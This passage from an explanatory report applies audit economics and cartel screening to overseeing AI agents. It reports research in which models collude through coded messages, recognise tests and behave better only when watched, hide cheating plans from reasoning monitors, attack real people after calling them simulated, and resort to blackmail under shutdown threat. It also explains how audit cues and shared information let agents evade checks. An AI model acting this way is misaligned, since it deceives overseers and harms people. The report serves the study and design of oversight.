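If two agents share a code, the partner receiving a message should react to its exact wording, while an outsider should react only to its meaning. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) tests for this difference. An overseer takes the saved text that the partner saw before acting, rewords the suspicious message without changing its meaning, and asks the model to act again. The overseer then repeats this with an outsider, a fresh copy of the model with the same role and public history but none of the partner's private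 instructions or notes.

Suppose the partner keeps its price in 90% of replays with the original message and 30% with the reworded one, a shift of 60 percentage points, or 0.6. If the outsider keeps its price half the time with either version, its shift is zero. The test result is the difference between the two shifts, 0.6.

Denamganaï tried this in a version of the metal auction that Agrawal and colleagues used, with three sellers and three buyers. In some markets, one seller used coded wording in its messages to tell another seller whether to hold or lower its price. The test result was 0.59 with the code and close to zero without one. It was also close to zero when the first seller openly announced its plans, even though the outsider reacted to the announcement. The test can therefore distinguish a private code from an ordinary message that influences everyone.

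Claude Haiku 5.5 monitored the same markets by reading the sellers' messages. It found no collusion in any of the 50 markets when it saw only the first seller's messages. When it saw every seller's messages, it flagged nine of the ten markets where the researcher had not told any sellers to collude, because sellers in them talked openly about minimum prices. These markets were supposed to be free of collusion, but a competition authority might well object to such talk between rivals, so it is debatable whether the flags were false alarms.

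The replay test misses codes that depend on what an agent chooses to talk about, because rewording keeps the meaning. It also misses sellers that keep prices high because they share a bonus, without using their messages to coordinate. The experiment used one model, a scripted speaker and a partner that had been told the code, so it does not show how well the test works on codes that agents invent themselves. The agents also did not know about the test or try to defeat it.

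Replays could still help detect more ordinary favouritism. The software company could show a reviewer the same faulty change twice, once under its partner's name and once under a stranger's. If the reviewer approved only its partner's version, it would be returning a favour. The comparison would not reveal a reviewer that had stopped running the tests on everyone's changes, because it would approve both versions.

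### Looking for collusion in the results

Of the kinds of evidence discussed here, only outcomes are also available to auditors of people, and competition authorities have used them for years. A screen is a statistical test for suspicious patterns in prices or bids. According to *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (2020), Switzerland's competition authority opened an investigation in 2013 essentially because of a screen and penalised the firms in 2016.

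Screens can also miss cartels. In 2003, Patrick Bajari and Lixin Ye proposed a test of whether firms bid independently. The Swiss paper cites research by Imhof in which this test did not flag many pairs of firms in a known cartel as collusive. In *Swimming in Dark Water* (2026), a study of cartels that imitate competition, the test flagged only two pairs of firms during a cartel's active period, after a correction for the number of pairs tested.

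Cartels can learn what a screen looks for and change their bids, and a badly designed screen can even help them. Suppose an authority investigates any sudden price cut because it might mean that a cartel is breaking up. A member that leaves the cartel and cuts its price then risks an investigation, which gives members another reason to stay. Ortner and colleagues warned in a 2021 draft of *Screening Adaptive Cartels* that cartels may use screens to discipline their members.

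*Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) proposes using "safe tests", which competitive firms pass almost certainly whatever their costs or market conditions. A firm that leaves the cartel and competes has nothing to fear from a safe test, so the cartel can't use the test to threaten it. In the paper's theoretical model, safe tests do not harm competitive industries or create new ways to sustain collusion. In some settings, they make every form of collusion unsustainable, even when the cartel knows about the test and adapts to it.

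One suspicious pattern is a gap just above the winning bid. Suppose the same contractor keeps winning road jobs at around $900,000 while no rival ever bids below $960,000. A contractor acting alone would bid higher, since it could do so with little risk of losing. If it keeps bidding around $900,000, it may be following an agreement about who should win. Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2023) study such "missing bids" and explain why safe tests can weaken a cartel that adapts. To pass the test, the cartel has to give up some of its options, which limits the future rewards and punishments it can use to keep members loyal.

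The two concrete suppliers from the discussion of disclosure show how this works. Colluding earned each of them $100,000 a quarter. A secret discount brought the cheat an extra $50,000 but started a price war that cut its earnings to $60,000 for three quarters, a loss of $120,000. If the suppliers have to lower their prices to pass a test, and colluding then earns each of them only $75,000 a quarter, the same price war costs the cheat only 3 × $15,000 = $45,000. If a secret discount still brings in an extra $50,000, cheating is profitable and the agreement collapses.

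The software company could apply the same idea to its reviewers by rerunning the required tests on the changes they approve. A reviewer that ran the tests properly will almost always pass this check. Colluding reviewers can adapt only by making sure the changes they approve pass the tests, which is most of what the company wanted, though they could still approve changes with faults that the tests don't cover. This check is safer than investigating every reviewer that approves more than 95% of changes, because that rule would flag an honest reviewer with an excellent partner, who might then start rejecting good work to look strict. Colosseum's regret measure has a similar problem, since honest mistakes also increase regret.

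### Why most alarms can be false

When collusion is rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false, as can most of agents' reports about one another. Suppose 1% of groups collude, and a monitor catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of honest groups. Out of 10,000 groups, it would flag 90 of the 100 that collude and 495 of the 9,900 that are honest. Only 90 of the 585 flagged groups, about 15%, would be colluding.

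Reducing false alarms can matter more than catching more colluders. Mohsin and Rahman's probe for free choices catches only 45% of attempts. But at a 1% false alarm rate, it would flag 45 colluding groups and 99 honest ones, so about 31% of its alarms would be correct, twice the share for the monitor that catches 90%. This assumes the false alarm rate would stay at 1% in real work, which is doubtful. When Mohsin and Rahman moved their best instruction-based probe between committees and code review, in either direction, a threshold set for 1% false alarms produced 2.5% to 4%.

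A monitor can also wait for more evidence before it accuses anyone. In the first example, a colluding group is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 times as likely as an honest group to set off the alarm. The monitor could give each group a starting score of 1, multiply it by 18 after every task with an alarm, and multiply it by 0.10 / 0.95 (about 0.11) after every task without one. If the company accuses a group only when its score reaches 100, an honest group has at most a 1% chance of ever being accused, however long the monitoring lasts. Alarms on the first two tasks would bring a group's score to 324, and the chance that it is colluding would rise from about 15% after the first alarm to about 77% after the second.

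Rose and colleagues describe this kind of sequential monitoring but have not yet tested it on a large scale. It works only if the error rates are right and one false alarm does not make another more likely. An honest group whose normal way of working looks suspicious would keep setting off the alarm.

### When detection becomes deterrence

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because an agent has less reason to behave honestly if it may face a penalty anyway. If a monitor checks every task and wrongly flags honest work at a rate a, the condition for deterrence becomes

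(d − a) × F ≥ g.

With a penalty of 20 points, the monitor that catches 90% of collusion and flags 5% of honest groups takes an average of 18 points from colluders and 1 point from honest agents. Colluding therefore adds 17 points to the average penalty, so the monitor deters collusion that gains less than that. A monitor that marks every run as collusion deters nothing, however large the penalty, because honest agents lose as many points as colluders.

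Penalties based on a bad monitor could encourage hidden collusion. In Denamganaï's auction, the monitor that read every seller's messages flagged nine of the ten markets where sellers had not been instructed to collude, but only six of the ten where sellers used the code without openly stating their plans. With a 20-point penalty, sellers would have lost an average of 18 points in the first kind of market and 12 in the second. The samples are small, but this is another reason to confirm an alarm with an audit before penalising anyone.

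The audit must also lead to consequences. *Cartel screening is for companies, law firms, and economic consultancies* (Harrington, 2021) describes the fight against cartels as detection, followed by prosecution and conviction, and then penalties. When OpenAI's security tool detected its agents' first message board, the run continued. But penalizing agents in training for what the audit finds can teach them to conceal their collusion.

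A monitor that the agents don't know about can catch collusion but can't deter it. If the company announces the monitor, however, the agents may become harder to catch. When Mohsin and Rahman told agents that a monitor was reading their messages and internal state, the share of collusion attempts it caught fell from 87% to 71%. It fell to 55% when they also told the colluders to evade it. Most of the loss came from a general drop in the monitor's scores, and the researchers recovered much of it by resetting the threshold. They tested whether the monitor could still catch warned agents, not whether the warning made fewer of them collude.

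## What changes when agents can predict or recognise an audit?

If the roads department's auditor visits building sites every Tuesday, contractors can lay thin asphalt on other days. They can also recognise an audit without knowing the schedule, for example by spotting the auditor's car. In both cases, agents can follow the rules during audits and break them the rest of the time.

### Fish sellers who learned the schedule

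Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular fish, every September while it breeds. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports a randomized experiment on enforcing the ban in street markets. Fish vendors travel in groups called circuits, which set up in different neighbourhoods on fixed days of the week. In September 2015, the fisheries service sent inspectors to 83 of 106 circuits. A vendor caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

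In 39 of the inspected circuits, the inspectors kept to a regular timetable, such as Monday and Wednesday at 9 a.m. In the other 44, the researchers picked the days at random each week without changing the number of visits. To measure illegal sales, they sent people posing as ordinary shoppers to ask for hake. The vendors did not know about these shoppers, and the researchers never told the government which stalls had sold to them.

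Hake sales fell everywhere during the month, but where inspections were unpredictable, the share of stalls selling hake fell by 19.2 percentage points more than in circuits with no inspections. Where inspections followed a regular timetable, the extra drop was only 6.0 points, which could easily be due to chance. If timing made no difference, a gap this large between the two drops would appear less than 4% of the time.

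Vendors inspected on a regular timetable seem to have moved their illegal sales to markets that inspectors did not visit. The same vendor was more likely to sell hake in a market where she had not met an inspector, and more likely to close her stall where she had. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the fisheries service chose which markets in a circuit to inspect, rather than selecting them at random.

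Vendors also learned to pass inspections while still selling hake. Some hid the fish in a cooler, and others put it on ice and claimed to have frozen it in August, an excuse inspectors often accepted. Few did either at the start of the month. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits hid it or passed it off as frozen, and after a fourth visit almost all did.

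This may explain why more frequent inspections did not work better. Sales fell by 16.2 points with one visit a week and by 7.0 with two, though chance could account for the difference. In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model, each visit raises the vendor's estimate of the audit probability p, but she also learns what inspectors overlook, which lowers the chance of detection d.

Suppose a day's hake is worth $50 to a vendor. If she sells it openly, any inspector who comes will notice and fine her $200, so a 25% chance of inspection is enough to deter her. Now suppose she learns to hide the fish, which loses her $5 in trade but fools the inspector 60% of the time. She then makes $45 before any fine, and each inspection costs her an average of $80 in fines, so deterring her takes a 56% chance of inspection.

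Random timing can fail when there are too few inspections. Suppose inspectors cover two markets, and vendors stop selling openly only if the chance of an inspection is at least 25%. If the inspectors have a total of 60% to divide between the markets, an even split gives 30% in each and deters open sales in both. If they have only 40%, an even split gives 20% in each and deters nobody, but announcing that they will put all 40% into one market deters open sales there. Similarly, a software company that can run only a few audits might do better to announce that it will concentrate on the code where a fault would do the most harm.

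### Drivers and civil servants

Drivers in Rajasthan, India, seem to have learned in much the same way. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo, Keniston and Singh, 2019) describes a randomized experiment on night-time checkpoints for drunk drivers. Some police stations kept their checkpoint at the most promising spot, while others moved it among three locations. The moving checkpoints reduced night accidents by 17% and night deaths by 25%. Fixed checkpoints had no clear effect, presumably because drunk drivers soon found another road. But moving checkpoints also covered more roads, so surprise may not explain the whole reduction.

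People can also adapt to the person who will judge them. In *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior*, de Janvry, He and colleagues (2023) ran a field experiment with more than 3,000 junior civil servants in China who each had two supervisors. Only one supervisor's rating would count, and that supervisor was chosen at random. Some civil servants learned which supervisor it was at the start of the year, and others only at the end.

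Employees who knew which supervisor's rating counted got better ratings from that supervisor than from the other, partly because they put more effort into tasks that supervisor cared about and could see. Those who did not know got similar ratings from both, and their colleagues thought they did better work. The software company could likewise avoid telling its two reviewers which person or model will audit them, because a reviewer that knows its auditor never opens the test files has little reason to check them carefully.

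### What a warning cue does to deterrence

Suppose the software company audits 200 of every 1,000 code changes, so p is 0.2. The audit team usually turns on an extra logging setting beforehand, which the reviewers can see. The setting is on for 180 of the 200 audited changes. Other teams sometimes use it too, so it is also on for 80 of the 800 unaudited changes.

The setting is off for the remaining 740 changes, and the company audits only 20 of these. A reviewer that sees it off therefore faces an audit chance of 20/740, or about 2.7%. In general, if a share a of audited cases and a share b of unaudited cases show a warning cue, the chance of an audit when there is no cue is

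p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)].

Suppose reviewers gain 2 points by skipping the tests but lose 20 if they are audited, because an audit always catches them. A 10% chance of an audit is then enough to deter them. The company audits 20% of its changes, but reviewers trying to maximise their points would still skip the tests on all 740 changes without the cue, where the chance of an audit is below 10%. They would run the tests on the 260 changes with the cue, where the chance is about 69%.

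The auditors would find skipped tests in 20 of their 200 audits, or 10%. Reviewers would also have skipped the tests on 720 of the 800 unaudited changes, or 90%. A company that treated its audits as a fair sample would conclude that reviewers skip the tests on about 100 of every 1,000 changes, when they skip them on 740.

Deterrence returns as the cue becomes less informative. The table varies only how often the cue appears before an audit.

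| Share of audited changes with the cue (a) | Chance of an audit without the cue | Do reviewers run the tests without the cue? |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.7% | No |
| 75% | 6.5% | No |
| 60% | 10.0% | Just |
| 30% | 16.3% | Yes |
| 10% | 20.0% | Yes |

In the last row, a equals b, so the cue carries no information and the reviewers face the same 20% chance every time. The company could also turn the setting on for more of the changes it does not audit, but it would need to do so for at least 77.5% of them. If it left the cue alone, it would need to audit half of all changes or raise the penalty from 20 points to 74.

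Colluding agents can predict audits more accurately by pooling what they notice. Suppose each of the two reviewers sees a different cue, and each cue appears in 60% of audited changes and 10% of the rest. A reviewer working alone would only just be deterred. If the two share what they saw and neither saw a cue, the chance of an audit falls to about 4.7%, assuming the cues appear independently.

Information about inspections also spread among the Chilean vendors. In uninspected markets within 10 kilometres of an inspected one, 4% of vendors hid or froze their hake, while none did so in markets farther away. OpenAI's agents used the message board to share a mistaken belief about their grader.

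### How often do AI models suspect a test?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models before their release. In one of its tests, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The technical report behind that publication, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), concludes that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

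Anthropic measures whether the suspicion affects what the model does. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity goes through each test transcript, and an AI judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, which describes Anthropic's testing of the model, 43% of transcripts fall in this range. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5, and criticises the card for giving almost no estimate of how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

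Models from other developers also suspect that they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never showing such awareness to nearly matching American ones within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the finding to a laboratory called Neo Research and lists Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models.

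These figures all describe how models behave in tests, so they correspond to a in the formula. Measuring how well a model recognises an audit also requires b, which is how often it suspects a test during real work. If Mythos 5.2 also suspected a test in 96% of its real tasks, its suspicion would not help it distinguish audits from real work, and a model that behaves well whenever it is suspicious would nearly always behave well. But if it suspected a test in only half of its real tasks, and the principal audited a fifth of the work, the chance of an audit when it did not suspect one would be about 2%.

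Even the figures for tests may be too low, since a model can suspect something without writing it down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing out any working, even when they would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recognising a test is probably easier than solving such problems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

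### Does suspicion change what a model does?

Telling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that it was being tested greatly reduced its cheating. In a task designed to tempt models into a forbidden shortcut, it took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the instructions opened with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate only fell from 57% to 53%.

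*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of the obvious traps, but did cheat on an ordinary programming task with a weak grader. It may have recognised the traps. If a company's audits resembled them, the auditors would see a much more honest agent than the company's customers do. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

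OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) got a different result in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas an agent that saves its good behaviour for tests should do better in them. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Correct and incorrect explanations of the purpose moved its success rate in opposite directions.

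The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the sentence that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour also mentioned what the benchmark measured. A model that suspects a test but misjudges its purpose may be careful about the wrong thing. The Chilean vendors benefited from knowing both when inspectors came and what they let pass. An auditor therefore has reason to conceal both when an audit will happen and what it will check. Some of Fable 5.2's improvement may also have come from being reminded to behave, and the same possibility makes the blackmail experiment with stated audit probabilities harder to interpret.

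Believing that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it stated, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

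In such cases the model's claim to have recognised a test looks more like an excuse than a belief. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model wrote that it thought nothing was real. It is also a mistake to take good behaviour at face value. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

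Deterrence depends partly on what an agent expects to follow from a test. An agent that expects someone to check its work has a reason to behave, but if it thinks the situation isn't real, it may conclude that it can do no harm. A principal that wants its agents to take every audit seriously should therefore apply the consequences to real work, so that agents don't take being watched as a sign that the stakes are imaginary.

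### Choosing the audit after the work is done

The simplest way to remove the cue is to decide what to audit only after the agents have finished. If the software company draws its 200 changes by lottery at the end of the month, no logging setting can reveal them while the agents work, because the company has not yet chosen them. In the formula, a then equals b. Olken's surprise survey of finished roads in Java had a similar advantage.

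Secret timing was expensive in Chile because inspectors had to be available for longer. The software company can avoid this expense if it keeps complete records of what its reviewers do. Those records must be stored where the agents cannot access them and must show whether a reviewer really ran the tests. An audit at the end of the month would still come too late to stop a faulty change that does its damage on the first day.

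A lottery does not stop agents from learning what auditors overlook. Two reviewers that remember ten audits will know which checks the auditor skips, just as the vendors learned that frozen hake would pass. The company can vary the checks or say less about how it caught a violation, but saying less makes it harder for an honest reviewer to learn what it did wrong.

### When an agent's own report attracts the audit

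Auditors with a limited budget tend to look first at work that somebody has flagged as important or doubtful. But if the agent under audit is the one that raises the flag, it can avoid scrutiny by not raising it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, using models that had to report what influenced their answers.

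In one example, a model decides which of two candidates is more likely to be hired. It then rates from 0 to 1 how much each factor, such as the candidates' experience, race or lateness, mattered. A checker tests a factor by changing it and seeing whether the model's answer changes. Each check costs money, so the checker has to choose which factors to test, and the obvious choice is the ones the model calls important.

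Even an honest report loses points when somebody checks it. Suppose experience changes the answer 90% of the time, and the model truthfully reports 0.9. The checker tries three variations, so it can only measure 0, one-third, two-thirds or 1. The model's loss is the square of the gap between its report and this measurement, which averages 0.03 points. If it reports 0 instead, the checker ignores experience and the model loses nothing.

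Zhang and colleagues calculated what an agent that cared only about its score would do in 4,000 cases. When the choice of checks depended on the agent's report, it reported that 36.9% of the factors had no influence, although they did. Adding a bonus for each reported factor that the checker examined led the agent to claim that irrelevant factors had influenced it. When the choice of checks did not depend on the report, the agent told the truth every time.

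The checker could still use the agent's report to choose 90% of its checks. Choosing the other 10% regardless of the report was enough to make about 98% of the reports truthful. Such a small share can be enough because, in the example, an agent that reports 0 loses 0.84 points on average if a check reaches the hidden factor, 28 times as much as it would lose with an honest report. With a 10% reserve and factors of equal importance, an honest report makes a check only about ten times as likely, so the agent loses more on average by hiding the factor.

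Five Qwen and DeepSeek models, choosing from a menu of possible reports, followed these incentives reliably only when they saw each option's expected score. With the scores shown, they almost always hid the factors under the first rule and told the truth under the second. When they saw only a description of the audit rule, they responded much more weakly. Over repeated rounds with feedback, they moved in the predicted direction without settling on the best strategy. The result with scores shown mostly shows that a model can pick the largest number, but an agent that gets feedback over thousands of tasks may learn the incentives without seeing the scores.

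The software company would have this problem if it audited only changes that a reviewer had marked as doubtful. Two colluding reviewers would mark nothing, and an honest one might stop raising doubts because each one triggered an audit. Chile's public buyers avoided auctions for a similar reason. The company can still follow up reported doubts first, as long as it also audits some unmarked changes at random.

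### Keeping up audits that find nothing

Random audits deter agents only if the auditor keeps carrying them out, but the auditor has less reason to continue when the audits succeed. Economists study this conflict in inspection games, in which an agent chooses whether to break a rule and an inspector chooses whether to look. If the inspector always looks, the agent obeys and the inspections waste money, but if the inspector never looks, the agent breaks the rule. In the only equilibrium, or stable combination of choices, both choose at random.

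Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, analyse such a game between an AI agent that solves problems and another that audits it. Suppose a reviewer gains 10 points by skipping the tests and loses 40 if the auditor looks. The auditor earns 20 points for catching a violation and pays 2 points for each audit. In equilibrium,

audit probability = 10 / 40 = 25%,

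share of honest reviews = (20 − 2) / 20 = 90%.

When the audit probability is 25%, the reviewer gains nothing on average by skipping the tests. When one review in ten is dishonest, an audit earns the auditor 2 points on average, which exactly offsets the 2 points the auditor gives up to run it.

Doubling the reviewer's penalty to 80 points halves the audit probability to 12.5%, but the share of honest reviews stays at 90%. The heavier penalty at first discourages cheating, so the auditor catches less of it and audits less often, until cheating is worth the risk again. To get more honest reviews, the company has to change the auditor's incentives. If the auditor earned 40 points per catch instead of 20, the honest share would rise to 95%.

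Training can push both agents in the same directions even if neither reasons about any of this. Agarwal and colleagues warn that training may never settle at the equilibrium, so they built a program that keeps adjusting the rewards as the two agents adapt. With a small coding model, this reduced confident but wrong answers by 52% compared with the best alternative they tried. However, these errors came from a single agent and did not involve collusion. An auditor that earns points for catches may also share those points with the agent it is supposed to catch.

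The company can avoid this game by committing to an audit rate in advance. If an independent program randomly selects 26% of the changes and the auditor has to check every selected change, calculating reviewers will run the tests. The audits will then keep finding nothing, and somebody will propose cutting them. The reviewers must believe that the company will keep auditing anyway. It could publish past selections to show that it has kept to the promised rate, without revealing what it will audit next.

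### Tests that pass for real work

Some violations are too dangerous to discover afterwards, so a principal may want to test its agents on invented tasks before trusting them with real ones. An agent that recognises the tests can follow the rules in all of them and then break the rules in real work. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, model an agent that can't tell the difference. The principal in their model can't punish the agent and can only decide whether to deploy it. The tests look exactly like the real task, and the principal wipes the agent's memory after each one. The agent therefore has to follow the rules equally often in tests and in real work.

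Suppose an agent has aims of its own. In real work it gains 4 points by breaking the rules and loses 1 by following them, and it gets nothing from a test or if the principal never uses it. The principal uses only agents that pass every test. If the agent follows the rules with probability γ and there are N tests, it can expect

γᴺ × [4(1 − γ) − γ].

The first part is the chance that the agent passes all the tests, and the second is what it then expects to gain from real work. The table shows what happens when the agent picks the γ that is best for it.

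| Tests | How often the agent follows the rules | Chance of passing every test | Chance of being used and then breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number, all recognisable | Always in tests, never in real work | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| 3 | 60% | 22% | 9% |
| 9 | 72% | 5% | 1.5% |

More tests help because most agents with harmful aims fail at least one, and those that pass them all behave better in real work, since they still can't tell that the tests are over. An agent that shares the principal's aims passes every test. Chen and colleagues show that enough tests will screen out nearly all harmful agents, even if the agents pick up some hints about which tasks are real.

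A principal that cannot wipe an agent's memory could keep the number of tests secret and random. An agent that has passed two tests would not know whether the third task was real. This works only if the principal sometimes gives an agent real work before learning enough about it, and agents will expect a principal that is free to change its mind to avoid that risk. Chen and colleagues prove that such tests are worthless without a binding commitment. If the principal can wipe agents' memories, it can screen them without any commitment.

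These results depend on an agent that calculates, cares only about real outcomes and keeps no notes. They also concern one agent at a time, and a pair is harder to fool. Suppose the software company wants to know whether a reviewer runs the tests, so it slips a faulty change into the queue under its partner's name. The reviewer may see nothing odd, but the partner can warn it that the change is not the partner's work. The company would do better to take a change the partner really submitted, add a fault before it reaches the reviewer, and hide the altered version from the partner until the reviewer has given its verdict.

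## Where does the comparison with human officials fail?

A roads department inspector fears losing a job and pension, remains the same person from one audit to the next, and decides separately from other inspectors whether to take a bribe. In the field experiments on officials, researchers could assume all three, but none is certain with AI agents. Principals do, however, have powers over AI agents that no government has over its staff.

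### What does an agent stand to lose?

Two Sydney waste companies, Bingo and Aussie Skips, agreed to charge more for handling building waste. An Australian court fined them a total of A$33.5 million, and their former chief executives received criminal sentences, personal fines and five-year bans on managing companies. Idowu and colleagues use the case to illustrate human sanctions. The sanctions they list for AI agents, such as lower scores and lost permissions, work differently.

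A lower score matters most during training, when the training program adjusts the model towards behaviour that scored well, so the penalty changes the agent itself. After training, a score is only text that the agent reads, and it affects the agent's behaviour only if the agent is trying to raise it.

Taking away a permission works even on an indifferent agent. A reviewer that has lost the right to approve code changes can't approve faulty ones. But this prevents violations instead of deterring them, and the company loses a reviewer.

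Shutting an agent down also ends its violations, but the threat of shutdown can backfire. The models in the blackmail experiments faced shutdown, and sellers in the metal auction kept their prices high under the same threat.

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) tested penalties in a simulated town whose residents all ran on a Grok model. The residents could steal from, intimidate or punch one another, and victims and witnesses could report them. Across ten runs the town imposed 57 sanctions, 54 of them on one agent, Anchor. Sanctioned agents typically committed their next crime within about an hour of simulated time. Anchor's instructions told it to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated a report as more conflict.

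The penalties were too small to show whether Anchor was immune to punishment, as it appears to be, or would have stopped if they were heavier. An agent gained 80 points of influence by intimidating someone and lost 210 if a report against it was proven. Residents reported only about a third of crimes, so the expected penalty was at most 0.33 × 210 = 69 points. That is less than the gain, so a calculating human would have carried on too.

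People often contribute more to a common pool when they can pay to punish free riders. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) gave language models the same option, but the option did not raise contributions at any model size tested. Some agents punished the most generous contributors.

Stating a small penalty can even make behaviour worse than stating none. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required certified suppliers, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 for an order of toner, while an uncertified one charged $2,800. Gemini 3 Flash always complied when the instructions stated the requirement firmly and mentioned no penalty. It complied 34% of the time when they added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, and always when an audit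 was likely and the fine was $7,200.

The small fine showed that breaking the rule was cheap, since even if an audit had been certain, the fine would only have cancelled the $2,400 saving. People can react the same way. Okamoto and colleagues compare their result to Gneezy and Rustichini's study of day-care centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. Here the AI agent is more like a person than like the offender in Becker's model.

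The models differed widely, however. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash obeyed the firmly worded rule every time, with or without the small fine. Some models also responded to news of enforcement, much as Brazilian mayors did. When Grok 4.1 Fast was told that another company had been fined, its compliance rose from 8% to 92%. The researchers ran each condition only 25 times, so the individual figures are rough.

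An official who breaks a rule to meet a deadline risks losing a pension, but the AI purchasing assistant had no such personal stake and only its instructions to guide it. When those instructions described the regulation neutrally and mentioned the small fine, an employee's appeal to an urgent deadline cut compliance to 9% or less in all twelve models.

### Punishment that teaches concealment

A principal that trains its own agents can use penalties to change their behavior, but the agents may not learn what it intended. Suppose a coding agent earns 10 points when its program passes the tests, and loses 10 if a monitor reading its written reasoning finds a plan to cheat. On a task it can't solve honestly, the agent scores zero if it is honest, zero if it writes down a plan to cheat and then cheats, and 10 if it cheats without writing down the plan. Training reinforces whatever scores best,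 so the agent learns to cheat without writing down the plan.

Baker and colleagues (2025) trained models against a monitor that read their reasoning, and found that penalising visible intent to misbehave could teach the models to hide that intent. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) lists several later studies with similar results.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, deliberately produced such a model. They trained a small coding model to pass the tests it could see while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. They then picked a version that often failed hidden tests but whose cheating the monitor caught only 1.4% of the time. Further training, which didn't use the monitor, rewarded the model for reasoning that carried more information about its eventual answer. This only partly reversed the damage,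 as the monitor then caught 37.4% of the cheating, with false alarms on 3.9% of honest work.

An agent's reasoning can become uninformative even if training never penalises it. Yan and Hewitt trained models with faulty rewards for their answers and no penalty on their reasoning. In one task, the instructions set a word limit, but answers that exceeded it earned a higher reward. The models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times as much. Across three tasks, a monitor reading the reasoning flagged only 18% of the cheating. An agent whose training rewarded collusion could similarly reason as if it were following the rules while it colluded.

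Developers have also penalised reasoning by accident. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that graders had seen the reasoning of several released models during training, against company policy. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, but points out that the tests could have missed a narrow effect. For example, a model that mentioned a harmful goal in one run in a thousand could have learned never to mention it. Anthropic made the same mistake in about 8% of training episodes for three models, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

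People also hide their plans from those who punish them. But the roads department never had access to its inspector's thoughts, so it loses little evidence by punishing a careless remark. The software company can read its agent's reasoning, and it could lose one of its best sources of evidence by punishing what it finds there. Penalties are safer when they depend on facts the agent can't change by rewording its reasoning, such as whether a log arrived, as in Luo and colleagues' training.

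Training also makes Becker's cheap policy of rare audits and enormous penalties less attractive. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) added audits to the training of a model that was learning to exploit a flawed grader. Auditing 2% of answers with a 50-point penalty carries the same expected penalty as auditing 5% with a 20-point penalty, but the more frequent audits worked better. A separate judge preferred the model's answers in 67.2% of comparisons after training with the rare, severe audits and in 66.6% after training without audits. The win rate rose by about 4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in audit probability. One likely reason is that a model learns from penalties it experiences, and rare audits provide few examples.

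### Copies and reputations

Dismissing a dishonest inspector removes that person and warns the others. If the software company deletes a dishonest AI reviewer and starts a fresh copy of the same model, the replacement is the same reviewer without its memories. In Cahyono's experiments, such replacements often took up the old collusion while it was still rewarded.

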